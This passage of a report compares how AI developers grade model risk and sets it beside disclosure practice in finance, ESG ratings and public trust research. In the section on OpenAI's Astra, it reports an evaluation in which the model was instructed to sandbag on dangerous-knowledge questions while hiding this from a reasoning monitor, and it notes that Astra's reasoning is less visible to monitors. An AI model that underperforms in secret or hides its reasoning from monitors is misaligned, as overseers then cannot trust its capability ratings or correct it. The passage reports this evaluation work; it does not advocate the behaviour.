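| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI uses the last column because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. Three of the four scores in that column are above their thresholds, and as a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, Astra's score is above the threshold only because of the adjustment for refusals. It answered 38 questions correctly and refused to answer another 16 in full.

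The thresholds are based on how well human experts perform, so they don't measure harm. To infer danger from expert-level answers, OpenAI assumes that a lack of hands-on laboratory knowledge is one of the main obstacles for novices. Active Site's trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory, is a reason to doubt that inference, though Astra is much stronger than the models in the trial. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

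Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level in biology. In one, the model has to predict how well bat coronaviruses enter cells through a protein found in 35 mammals. Astra's best score was 0.45, and the threshold was 0.75. OpenAI says such thresholds are difficult to set, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It introduced three of the four tests with this model and expects to change the methods and thresholds again. If the next model is also rated High, readers won't be able to tell from the label whether it came closer to Critical.

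A rating below a threshold also depends on the model having done its best. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that reads its written reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is evidence that it can underperform secretly, not that it intends to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. This weakens a rating of "not Critical" much more than a rating of "Critical", because a model can hide an ability but can't fake a working attack.

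### How Astra became Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model.

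The most important evidence came from experiments in which experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could use the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it broke into a widely used browser, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

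Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". The system card describes two successes of this kind in OpenAI's own experiments, so OpenAI had to judge that Astra could repeat them elsewhere. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular used different targets and tested the model without access to the public internet. They suggest that Astra is close to the boundary of the definition, not far beyond it.

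A reader can infer from the change in wording that OpenAI became more certain about what Astra could do, but not that the danger grew during those weeks. OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards over the same period, so the risk to the public could have fallen even though the level rose.

The first announcement was also the more consequential one, because most of the new precautions began then. Acting before the evidence is conclusive makes sense when a missed danger costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose that failing to protect a model that really is Critical costs 20 times as much as protecting one that isn't. If the probability that the model is Critical is p, protecting it is worthwhile when

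20p > 1 − p,

which means when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. OpenAI published neither a probability nor a ratio of costs. Depending on both, "cannot rule out" could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and the precautions would be reasonable in either case.

Demanding precautions are also evidence that a developer takes a risk level seriously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Staff who receive an urgent alert are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The possible Critical level was only one reason for these precautions. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, after which it stopped some of its training for two weeks.

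It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rules. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August it was still promising to "evolve" the framework, and in September it applied the 2025 definition to Astra word for word. It had paused some work on Astra and continued other work under stricter controls.

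OpenAI can reply that it did specify strong safeguards and that its advisory group examined them in an internal report. The public has a summary of that report, which leaves out details that could help attackers, and the company's conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But the framework contains no Critical standard to compare the safeguards with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already objected that the framework's sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, and that it therefore isn't much of a commitment. "Sufficiently" could mean that a company has to be 80% sure its safeguards work or 99% sure, and being 99% sure requires much better evidence.

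### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic rates some capabilities by thresholds, as OpenAI does, and some risks in words. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it could help more expert groups make new and far more destructive ones. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has reached a threshold, based on knowledge tests, probing by experts and trials with human participants. The safeguards for CB-1 include tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests.

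Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and made Risk Reports a central part of it. In these reports, the company describes what its models can do, how they could cause harm and what safeguards are in place, and then rates the overall risk, usually with a phrase. Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5.

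This change means that Anthropic either thought the risk was higher or was less able to show that it was very low. The company released both models, so a reader can also infer that it considered both levels of risk acceptable.

The size of the change is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" meant a chance of disaster below 0.1% and "low" meant a chance from 0.1% to 1%. A small rise from 0.09% to 0.11% would then change the label, but a roughly eightfold rise from 0.11% to 0.9% would not.

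A reader can't tell the cause from the words either. The newer model might behave worse, or be more capable of doing damage if it misbehaved. Anthropic might have given it more freedom inside the company, or found a weakness in its own monitoring that had been there all along. These explanations call for different responses, and in the last case the older model was riskier than its rating suggested.

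A risk level sums up in one word evidence that can point in different directions, as OpenAI's results for Astra show. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore seems to misbehave less often, but people have less chance of noticing if it does, because it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Whether the overall risk rose or fell depends on how someone weighs these findings.

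Labels from different companies are even harder to compare. Astra's "Critical" label describes what it can do in cyberattacks before any safeguards, while Claude Opus 5.5's "low" label describes the risk of misalignment after Anthropic has taken its safeguards into account. The labels therefore don't show that Astra is more dangerous than Claude Opus 5.5.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

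Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches one when it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The company tests its models regularly and sets an alert threshold below each level to give itself time to prepare. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for a cybersecurity level, but not the level itself. When a model reaches a level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body reviews the safety case before release.

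An alert has much the same function as OpenAI's "cannot rule out", but it is a fixed part of the procedure. A reader who sees that a model has passed an alert threshold knows the company considers the next level within reach. OpenAI's two levels don't provide this information, and OpenAI had to explain Astra's position in a separate announcement.

### What ordered levels lose

An organisation can put its grades for likelihood and severity on the two axes of a matrix instead of multiplying them. The simplest version has two rows and two columns. Suppose a company calls a probability high if it is above 50% and a loss high if it is above €50 million. A risk that is high on both axes gets the top rating, a risk high on only one gets a medium rating, and the rest get a low rating.

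A 51% chance of losing €51 million is high in both probability and severity, so it gets a higher rating than a 49% chance of losing €100 million, which is high only in severity. But the expected loss is €26 million in the first case and €49 million in the second. A company that deals with its top-rated risks first would start with the risk that has about half the expected loss.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined such errors in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and showed that a matrix can reliably rank only a small share of pairs of risks. If probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, losses are spread evenly from 0 to €100 million, and the two are independent, each cell of a two-by-two matrix contains a quarter of all risks. The ratings guarantee the correct order only when one risk is high on both axes and the other is low on both, because the first then has an expected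 loss above €25 million and the second has one below it. The chance that two random risks form such a pair is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or one in eight.

The matrix does worst when frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms tend to be large. In Cox's example, translated into euros, each risk's probability in percent and loss in millions add up to 75. A 37.5% chance of losing €37.5 million is low on both axes and has an expected loss of about €14 million. A 65% chance of losing €10 million gets a medium rating, but its expected loss is only €6.5 million. Every risk in the example with a low rating has a larger expected loss than every risk with a medium rating, so tossing a coin to decide which risk to deal with first would work better than using the matrix. Harm from AI plausibly has a similar pattern, with frequent small frauds at one end and rare catastrophes at the other. Smaller cells reduce these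 errors, but two nearly identical risks can still fall on different sides of a boundary.

OpenAI's levels have a similar severity cutoff, though they don't come from a matrix. A model certain to enable $50 billion of fraud would fall below the company's definition of severe harm, while a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage would meet it, even though its expected damage is a tenth as large. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst dangers get enough attention, and that it handles smaller harms in other ways. That choice is defensible, but it means a model without a High or Critical rating may still be harmful.

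A reader also learns little from the framework about models below the first threshold. OpenAI's original version had four levels, but the company removed "Low" and "Medium" in 2025 because nothing in its procedures depended on them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, concedes that the lower levels may have had no procedural function but argues that they helped people think about how capable models were. With them, the commentator could place models on a scale from 0.0 to 4.0. Using decimals in this way treats an ordinal scale as an interval scale, but even without decimals, four levels would let a reader see a model move from the bottom towards High before it got there.

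### How much risk is acceptable?

A level is easier to interpret if the developer has also said how much risk it is willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at SaferAI, examined whether developers do this. It scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% on one it covers in an exemplary way. One or more researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked all of them for consistency.

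The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. Its average of 34% was the highest total, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median company scored 18%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from not using methods that at least one company already uses.

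All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. They often set thresholds using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. One of the criteria accepts a description of a scenario, so the low scores don't simply reflect missing numbers. Ziosi and colleagues give an example of a goal from safety engineering: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An engineer can check a design against this goal even though it includes no probability.

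OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" would allow a 1% chance a year of causing $200 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $2 billion a year, or a one-in-a-million chance, which is an expected loss of $200,000 a year.

The study also found that companies often leave decisions open. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and several measure their own risk relative to competitors. For example, if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework lets it relax its own, provided it says so publicly, overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and it stays more protective than that developer. Two models with the same risk level could therefore have different safeguards.

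The study's totals need the same caution as any other score. The gap between 34% and 33% means nothing, because the weights and many of the ratings depend on judgement. Meta scored 21%, one point above Google DeepMind, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch assessed companies' wider safety practices, whereas Stelling and colleagues counted only written commitments. Under their method, a company can score well on detailed promises it breaks, or badly on a vague document despite having careful staff. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The score for Anthropic is out of date because it covers the company's policy before the February 2026 rewrite. The finding on risk tolerance is more robust than the ranking, since even a generous reader would struggle to find a stated limit in most of these documents.

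### The case for levels

Unlike an estimate of expected harm, a risk level can be reliable when the underlying risk is very uncertain. Astra's unadjusted score on the virology test was about 25 points above the threshold. With 322 questions, the standard error is roughly 2.8 points, so chance can't explain the result. Nobody could estimate deaths from bioterrorism with anything like that confidence, but OpenAI can still decide that a model with such a score needs strong safeguards, and the decision will be the same whether the true risk is 0.1% or 1% a year.

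A threshold also sets in advance what action will follow from what evidence. Koessler and colleagues saw the same benefit in limits on risk. A published description such as "can break into many hardened systems without help" is harder to adjust than the assumptions behind a numerical estimate, and outsiders can test the model against it. OpenAI's response in August took a day, whereas a full risk model with expert estimates for each kind of cyberattack would have taken months.

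By this standard, it was reasonable for OpenAI to drop the levels that triggered no action. But the argument depends on how firmly a level is tied to an action. If a level leads to a fixed set of safeguards, a reader can tell from it what the company will do, even if they learn little about the size of the danger. When the company decides on the safeguards only afterwards, the reader has to trust its judgement about both the level and the response.

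In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company also reported that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These reviews add checks, but OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, without saying when they must be. Readers also cannot tell from a risk level alone whether OpenAI will release a model, since it released Astra with a Critical rating but kept its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, inside the company.

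### A threshold for all developers

Shared thresholds would make different companies' risk levels comparable. OpenAI proposed some in late 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Under the proposal, companies would have to show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability level. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model.

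OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the pieces that actually follow the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity doesn't depend on a set of exam questions, so models can't make it useless by scoring 100%, as they do with ordinary benchmarks.

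But perplexity has no common unit either. Suppose two models each give the next word in a sentence a probability of 1/64. One treats the word as a single piece, so its perplexity is 64. The other splits it into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/8, so its perplexity is 8, although the two predictions are equally good. Converting to a common unit, such as perplexity per word, would solve this problem, but developers would also have to agree on which text to test the models on.

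InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which account for much of the recent progress in AI. OpenAI published the trend for its own models to encourage a common measure, but it calculated the values with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

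## What do companies disclose in finance when no market price exists?

Outsiders can't repeat the calculation behind OpenAI's perplexity values. Investors have a similar problem with assets that nobody trades, such as stakes in private companies, because they have to rely on the owner's estimate of the value. Accounting rules allow such estimates but require the owner to explain them, and to explain more when the estimate relies less on market data.

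### Three levels of fair value

The fair value of an asset is the price its owner would receive in an orderly sale on the reporting date. The international standard IFRS 13 and its US counterpart, ASC 820, divide fair values into three levels:

- Level 1 uses the quoted price of an identical item in an active market. A company that owns listed shares multiplies the share price by the number of shares.
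- Level 2 uses other market data. An owner might value a bond that rarely trades from the yields on similar bonds.
- Level 3 depends significantly on at least one unobservable input, an assumption that no market data can confirm.

The weakest important input determines the level, so a valuation with nine market prices and one crucial guess belongs in Level 3.

Suppose a fund owns 10% of a private software company with annual sales of €40 million. Similar listed companies are worth about five times their annual sales, and the fund assumes that this multiple fits its own company too. It then deducts 20% because a private stake is hard to sell. The stake is worth

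10% × €40 million × 5 × (1 − 0.20) = €16 million.

Under IFRS 13, the fund would have to disclose roughly the following:

| Disclosure | In the example |
|---|---|
| Value and level | €16 million, Level 3 |
| Method | A multiple of annual sales, minus a discount for lack of marketability |
| Significant unobservable inputs | Multiple of 5, discount of 20% |
| Narrative of sensitivity | A higher multiple would raise the value, and a higher discount would lower it |
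| Effect of reasonable alternatives | €12.0 million to €20.4 million |

The last row assumes that the fund could reasonably have chosen a multiple from 4 to 6 and a discount from 15% to 25%. Changing only the multiple moves the value by €3.2 million in either direction, while changing only the discount moves it by €1 million, so an investor who doubts the valuation should look at the multiple first. The fund also has to explain in the narrative how the inputs affect each other. If a slump in the software industry would lower the multiple and make the stake harder to sell, both changes would reduce the stake's value.

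Funds usually report similar holdings as a group, with the range of inputs they used across the group. Readers can easily mistake this range for a margin of error. A fund that valued one company at five times its sales and a faster-growing one at eight times would report multiples from 5 to 8, even if it were certain of both. The amount a valuation would change under other reasonable inputs is closer to a margin of error, but US rules require funds only to describe this sensitivity in words, not to report the amounts.

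Companies also have to show how much of the year's change in Level 3 values came from purchases and sales and how much from new estimates. New estimates can dominate a company's results. CNA's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion* (2026) reports that $72 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026 came from a higher estimate of the value of its convertible notes. Lenders could exchange these notes for shares, so Anthropic owed them more as the estimated value of its shares rose, although it paid out no cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi treats the notes as already converted and considers the company profitable. A reader who saw only the total loss could wrongly conclude that the business was failing.

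### Do investors believe Level 3 values?

Researchers have tested this by comparing banks' share prices with the assets they report. If investors trust Level 3 values as much as Level 1 values, an extra dollar of either should go with about the same increase in share value. Song, Thomas and Yi (2010) found that the increase was smaller for Level 3 assets in US banks' reports for 2008. The gap was narrower at banks with strong corporate governance, such as independent boards. Goh, Li, Ng and Yong (2015) found that the gap also shrank as markets recovered from the financial crisis.

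But banks with many Level 3 assets may have had other problems in 2008, and the effects of those problems could be mistaken for effects of the valuations. Lawrence, Siriviriyakul and Sloan (2016) avoided much of this difficulty by studying closed-end funds, which hold almost all their assets at fair value. They found that investors valued Level 3 assets about as highly as other fair-value assets. So investors probably don't discount every estimate based on unobservable inputs, but they become wary when they have reasons to distrust the company or the market.

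Written explanation may help. Chung, Goh, Ng and Yong (2017) found that investors gave more weight to Level 3 estimates from companies that voluntarily described how they checked their fair values. But companies with careful valuations probably have more to describe, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of careful valuation.

### Market risk in three formats

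A fair value states what an asset is worth now. Since 1997, a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) called Item 305 has also required larger listed companies to report what they could lose if interest rates, exchange rates or other market prices change. A company can choose among three formats:

- a table of its financial instruments by maturity, from which readers can make their own calculations
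- a sensitivity analysis, which gives the loss from a hypothetical change in prices
- value at risk, a loss that the company expects to exceed only rarely, such as on 5% of days.

Two companies with identical bonds could correctly report figures that differ by a factor of ten if one used a sensitivity analysis and the other used value at risk. Suppose each owns $100 million of bonds that lose 5% of their value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. A sensitivity analysis of a one-point rise gives a loss of $5 million. But rates usually move far less in a day. If their daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.06 points, the bonds' value has a daily standard deviation of $0.3 million. Losses exceed 1.645 standard deviations on 5% of days, so the one-day value at risk at 95% confidence is about $0.5 million.

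Item 305 therefore requires a company that uses either of the last two formats to describe its model and main assumptions. Whatever format it uses, a company must also explain in words its main risks, how it manages them and what has changed since the previous year.

Linsmeier, Thornton, Venkatachalam and Welker (2002) found some evidence that the rule helped investors. After companies began to publish these disclosures, trading in their shares reacted less to changes in interest rates, exchange rates and commodity prices. The researchers attribute this to less disagreement among investors about what such changes meant for each company. Jorion (2002) tested the numbers more directly and found that value at risk at eight large US banks helped predict how much their trading revenue would vary.

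Pérignon and Smith (2010) reported less encouraging results. Banks in several countries disclosed more between 1996 and 2005, but their disclosures did not become more accurate. The most popular method, which applies past price changes to a bank's current holdings, revealed very little about future swings in revenue. Pérignon and Smith could test this because banks earn or lose trading revenue every day, which provided many results to compare with the forecasts.

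### ESG ratings

ESG ratings grade companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. They are a closer parallel to AI risk scores than measures of market risk are, because market risk can be expressed in dollars, while ESG ratings have no common unit and no market price.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ESG ratings from six agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's have a correlation above 0.9. Credit raters predict a definite outcome, whether a borrower will repay, and they eventually learn whether they were right.

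Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and traced the disagreement to three causes. Measurement accounted for 56% of it, because agencies judge the same category by different indicators. One might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Differences in scope, where one agency counts something like lobbying and another ignores it, accounted for 38%, and differences in how agencies weighted the categories accounted for 6%. An agency that rated a company highly in one category also tended to rate it highly in others, so its overall impression of the company may have influenced its grades in each category.

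If AI scores resemble ESG ratings in this respect, publishing the weights of a combined index would do little to explain why two indices disagree. Readers would learn more from how each publisher ran its tests. For example, ARC Prize's two scores for Astra differed only because of the harness.

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Extra information gives raters more to interpret, and without a shared standard they interpret it differently.

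The European Union now regulates agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance factors, but lets them choose their methods. Under Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since 2 July 2026, agencies that operate in the EU generally need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority or approval by another route. They must publish information about their methods and disclose whether a rating covers the financial risk to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both. An agency that combines the three factors into one rating must publish their weights. Two agencies can still give the same company opposite ratings, but readers can now check whether they were trying to measure the same thing. It is too early to tell whether the rules reduce disagreement.

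### AI in company reports

US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to their investors. If an AI model could harm many people but barely affect its developer's profits, the developer might not have to disclose that harm.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports to the SEC for 2020 to 2024 (*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025). The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43%. In 2024, more than a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, so many of them were probably thinking of competitors, hackers or new laws.

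The researchers then read the AI statements of 50 companies closely, including the ten largest US technology companies. Most statements concerned legal trouble and competition. Many used vague phrases that would fit almost any company, and the largest technology companies tended to blame harm on misuse by others. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, job losses or environmental damage from AI. The sample is small, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed, so the study can't show how specialised AI developers would describe such dangers to investors.

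Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) counts 88 risk factors, the first of which is that the company's models have behaved in ways nobody intended and may do so again. This disclosure is far more specific than the statements in the earlier study.

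The prospectus is still written for investors. It warns that a serious accident with any company's advanced AI could lead to public backlash and regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly.

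Anthropic is much more precise about money than about catastrophe. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the company's amended filing of 2 November puts its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion. For agreements without a fixed amount, Anthropic gives a range, estimating a further $150 billion to $175 billion. The warnings about catastrophe that these reports quote give neither a probability nor a range. OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with this one; it filed confidentially in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026).

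Some groups want companies to report the wider effects too. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, covers both risks to the company and effects on people, society and the environment. It recommends that companies describe their governance, strategy and risk management, and the metrics and targets they use. Partnership on AI considers many AI risks unsuited to numerical measurement, and says decision makers often need "numbers with context".

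The draft is voluntary and builds on existing reporting standards, none of which has a separate AI topic. It suggests metrics such as safety incidents and audit results but gives no common definition of an incident, so a company that records every minor fault would look worse than one that records only disasters. The draft would probably make the narrative more complete without making the numbers comparable.

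### Do insurance, prediction markets or share prices supply a price?

An insurance premium looks like a price for risk, and some insurers sell cover for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered policies for AI that performs worse than promised, and in 2025 Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, launched similar cover through the Lloyd's market. Other insurers have moved away from the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

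An insurance premium pays for the losses the policy covers, plus the insurer's costs and profit. Suppose an AI failure has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year and would cause €500 million of damage, but the policy pays at most €10 million. The expected damage is €500,000 a year, but the expected payout is only €10,000. If the insurer charges €15,000, the premium is 3% of the expected damage. Premiums can reflect the risk of frequent, limited failures, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information, because insurers use the claims they receive to correct their prices. They reflect much less of the risk of catastrophes, because the damage would exceed the limits of ordinary policies.

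On the prediction market Polymarket, people have bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. A share pays $1 if the chosen company wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents suggests a probability of about 70%. The winner is the company at the top of a public leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The market therefore prices a company's chance of leading that ranking on a certain date. The size of the lead doesn't affect the payout and has no direct connection to how dangerous the model is.

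Traders who guess badly lose money on these bets, as they do in other markets. A market on cyberattack losses could work the same way if traders agreed on whose count to use, but this wouldn't work for human extinction because no one would be alive to collect the winnings.

AI companies' shares have a price too. Investors paid $81.3 billion for shares in Anthropic's offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share price reflects expected profits, including the risk that lawsuits or new laws will reduce them. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so the price leaves out most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to others. Similarly, thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. A new AI ability to break into computer systems could even raise the share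 price if customers wanted it for defence.

### When a sale checks the estimate

Anthropic's listing also shows how a sale can check a valuation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its ordinary shares had no public market before the offering. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) worked out the board's estimate of the share value from a footnote. Anthropic had recorded a $2 billion expense for about 28 million shares it owed to charities, which implies about $71.43 a share at the end of September. Both figures are rounded, so the board's estimate could be anywhere from about $69.50 to $73.40. It included a discount for lack of marketability, like the one in the fund's valuation.

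Seven weeks later, Anthropic sold shares at $83. On the first day of trading they opened at $111.50 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The closing price was about 36% above the board's estimate of $71.43, but the board's error may have been smaller than that. A marketability discount of 14% would account for the whole gap between $71.43 and $83, and investors had also received new information in the meantime. Still, the sale narrowed the range of plausible estimates, and the board would have struggled to justify a September valuation of $20.

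When a company sells an asset, the price can be compared with the company's earlier valuation. Many estimates of AI risk can never be checked this way. A year without a catastrophe provides almost no evidence about a small annual probability, and an AI developer may change its safeguards or withdraw a model before anyone learns whether the original estimate was reasonable. Outsiders can still examine the assumptions and reasoning behind the estimate.

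## What do the public understand from numbers, grades and words?

An investor may read the notes that explain a valuation, but most people who hear about an AI model see only a percentage, a grade or a phrase such as "low risk" in a news story. Publishers have to decide how to present the uncertainty in these figures, and many scientists fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Psychologists have used official statistics to test whether it does.

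### Ranges and verbal warnings

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of people out of work at 1,484,000. One group read only that figure. A second group also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

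Participants then rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Averaged over the three topics, the results were:

| | No uncertainty | Range | Verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The verbal warning lowered both kinds of trust. The effects of the range were small enough to be chance.

Combining the four online experiments gives a more precise estimate. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. If the answers follow bell curves, a random person from the group with higher trust would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group 54% of the time for the range and 65% for the warning, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. These percentages are Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference in standard deviations and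 Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source (0.03), while the warning had a small one (0.21).

The warning also contained less information than the range, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words instead of numbers. Someone who reads the range knows that at least 1.4 million people are probably out of work, while "somewhat higher or lower" gives no limits.

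The third experiment included a milder wording, in a news article about a fall in unemployment. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" trusted the figure as much as those who saw "116,000", but they didn't consider it any more uncertain.

Small differences in how a range is written may also affect trust. In the same experiment, "116,000 (±99,000)" significantly reduced trust in the number, but "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" didn't, although the limits are identical. The fourth experiment, which used migration figures and a national sample, did not replicate this result, so it may have been due to chance. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the migration figure less, but they reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else.

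The second experiment is the most worrying for anyone who publishes confidence intervals. Van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others, but this made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Participants noticed the range but learned little from its width, perhaps because they didn't know what width was normal.

The main result also held outside the laboratory. In October 2019, the BBC News website showed its readers different versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was slightly more uncertain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues then tested figures about COVID-19 on 10,519 people in several countries (*The effects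 of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, 2021). Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number, but not in its source.

None of these experiments used AI benchmark scores or risk ratings, so applying them to AI is an inference. The inference is reasonable for the basic finding that giving a range reduces trust only slightly. But people know what unemployment is, and the statistical office that counts the unemployed has no product to sell. An AI developer does, so readers could see a range for its own model's risk as either honest or evasive. The ranges for AI can also be far wider. The top of Righetti's range for the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic is almost 90 times the bottom, and readers may conclude that nobody knows anything.

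The width of an interval is probably also harder to interpret when the estimate is about AI. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's o1 model is about three index points wide, and a reader who doesn't know whether three points is a lot can't tell whether the estimate is precise.

### Words for probabilities

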